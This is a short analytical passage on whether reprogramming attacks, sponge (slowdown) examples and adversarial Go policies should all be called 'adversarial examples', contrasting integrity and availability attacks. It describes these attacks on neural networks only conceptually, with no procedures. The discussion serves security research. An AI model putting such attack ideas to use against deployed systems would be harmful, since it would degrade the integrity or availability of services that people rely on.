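Reprogramming and slowdown attacks have the strongest claim to be new kinds of adversarial example, because the attacker's goal can't be described as a wrong label, whichever label counts as right. A slowdown attack can make a model too slow to use even if the model resists every attempt to change its labels. Elsayed and colleagues treat reprogramming as a kind of adversarial attack. They start from OpenAI's broad definition of an adversarial example, an input designed to make the model err, and extend the attacker's aim from producing a particular output to making the model perform a whole function.

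Security researchers have a good reason to distinguish sponge examples from adversarial examples. They separate attacks on integrity, which make a system's output wrong, from attacks on availability, which stop people from using it. Shumailov and colleagues list adversarial examples among the existing attacks on integrity or confidentiality and present sponge examples as a threat to availability. Yet *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks*, an announcement of the same research posted by Schneier, calls sponge examples "adversarial examples" that make a network use more energy or time. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which would put a slow translation and a false label in different categories.

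A shared name can also mislead people about defences. A robust accuracy of 75% means that the model labels 75% of test inputs correctly under small perturbations, but someone who reads it as resistance to all "adversarial examples" might expect the model to withstand hidden instructions or inputs that make it use excessive computation as well. Separate names, however, can hide a common problem, such as good average performance masking very bad worst cases. Shumailov and colleagues criticise hardware designers for looking only at average performance, and Wang and colleagues found that superhuman average play didn't prevent disastrous defeats.

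The word "example" fits some of these attacks better than others. A labelled apple or a sponge text is a single input that someone can save and send to another model. A reprogramming frame is useful only after the attacker combines it with his own data. An adversarial policy for Go produces inputs, in the form of board positions, but is not itself an input. Developers can train on those positions, but an attacker can train the policy to produce others.
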